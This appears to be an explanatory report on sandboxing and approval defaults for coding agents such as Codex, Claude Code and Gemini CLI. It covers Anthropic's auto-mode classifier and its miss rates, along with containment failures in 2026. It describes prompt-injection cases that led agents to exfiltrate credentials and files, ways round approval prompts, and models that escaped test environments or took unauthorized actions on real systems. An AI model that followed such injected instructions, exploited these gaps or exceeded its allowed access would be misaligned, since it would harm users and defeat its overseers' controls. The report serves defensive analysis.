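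Users who keep the sandbox may have to weaken it. The software company makandra let Claude Code's sandbox use all Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Hartherz (2026) explains in *Claude Code Sandbox* that the agent otherwise couldn't run tests and would have to leave the sandbox more often, and he considered the risk acceptable. Anthropic warns that some sockets give access to powerful system services, and that allowing Docker's socket would effectively give access to the whole computer.

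This configuration work can take up all the time a sandbox saves. A developer who spends half an hour getting a project to run inside one would need just over two of the two-hour tasks above to recover that time. That is worthwhile for someone who uses the agent every day on one project, but perhaps not for someone trying it once. Companies also can't use their security software to monitor activity inside a virtual machine. Cowork lets administrators collect records of what the agent did, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

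Developers can reduce the loss of function by dividing a task into stages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, does this in the cloud. A setup stage has network access to install the software a project needs. Before the agent begins, the system removes any passwords and keys and, unless the user has allowed internet access, disconnects the network. This works when developers know in advance what a task will need.

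### What coding agents turn on by default

The main coding agents differ in which protection they use by default.

| Agent | Sandbox by default | Who approves risky actions by default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, on the user's computer | On, with no network access | The user, when the agent needs to leave the sandbox |
| Claude Code | Off | A classifier on individual and team plans since August 2026 |
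| Gemini CLI | Off while the user approves actions | The user |

Codex can normally edit files and run commands inside the project folder without approval. The recommended setting for folders without version control is read-only access, because a bad edit there would be harder to undo. Users can choose to let an automatic reviewer answer approval requests. OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. According to its account of its internal use, it requires them to run Codex in a sandbox, limits network access to expected destinations and turns on automatic review.

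Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* states that the sandbox is off by default but turns on when users switch to "YOLO" mode, which approves every action automatically. Google thus treats the sandbox as a replacement for the user's judgement. However, the default sandbox profile on a Mac limits only where commands can write. It leaves network access open and lets commands read most files, so it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from sending private data to an attacker.

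Docker's product for running agents gives each agent its own microVM and skips approval prompts by default. Docker defends this default by saying, "The sandbox is the safety, not the prompt."

Claude Code's sandbox was still optional in mid-2026. If a user turns it on but it can't start, for example because required software is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Companies can set Claude Code to refuse to run commands in that case. Some Meltdown fixes similarly left page-table isolation off on the machines where it was slowest. With either default, a person may believe they have a protection that isn't running.

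Performance overhead probably doesn't explain why Codex has a sandbox on by default and Claude Code doesn't. Both use Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux, so their overhead should be similar. Anthropic's stated objection is the effort. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The code editor Zed also has a sandbox for agents. Its documentation warns that "a disabled sandbox is not a very effective sandbox", and its developers chose a default that balances security with convenience.

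### Letting a classifier approve actions

Anthropic's auto mode is an alternative to both sandboxes and constant prompts. It uses a classifier to approve or block actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, must wait until the classifier approves them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

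The classifier is a two-stage cascade. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

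The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more than twice as many unwanted actions. Anthropic accepted this because it wanted agents to work for long periods without interruption. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily approved overwriting the project's history.

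A false alarm usually takes little of the user's time because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and tries a safer method. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

In Anthropic's study, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. Anthropic still says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of important systems. A developer who reads every command closely may do better than auto mode, but the study suggests few people do this for long.

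Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker evidence. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test of prompt injection, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attacks, and none succeeded. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows little about what the classifier added.

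Auto mode adds some computing overhead. When the feature launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said it might slightly affect cost and latency. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans and stopped charging those subscribers for the extra tokens the classifier uses, which gave them one less reason to turn it off. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that people can leave running for hours.

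A classifier that relies on the user's wishes can fail when the user has been tricked. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and, hidden among them, an instruction to send secret login details to an outside address. Claude sent the details in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped this reliably, because the instruction appeared to come from the user. An approval prompt can also come too late. Outside researchers reported three flaws that let a malicious project run code while Claude Code was starting up, before it displayed the prompt for the user to confirm that they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the software wait for the user's answer.

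### The containment failures of 2026

Some of the most serious failures to contain AI agents in 2026 happened during security tests, and none of the published explanations involves someone leaving a sandbox off to save time. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models were instructed to find hidden information in a simulated network and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

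Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the connection. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It also criticizes the models for tending to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real.

The evaluations lacked a check of the isolation itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that testing every route to the internet beforehand, and watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem. The affected runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a ten-minute connection test before each run would have added less than 2%. The test was therefore probably overlooked rather than skipped to save time.

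The tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, because they were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later tried auto mode's classifiers on the three incidents it had studied most closely and found that the classifiers would have blocked two of them.

Other failures had different causes. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a Claude model took unauthorized actions on the internet during a UK AI Security Institute test, after the testers had deliberately given it access.

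Permitted connections can be a weakness in ordinary products as well. Cowork's sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. Outside researchers showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox enforced its rules correctly, but those rules covered only where traffic went. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that also checks whose account each request uses.
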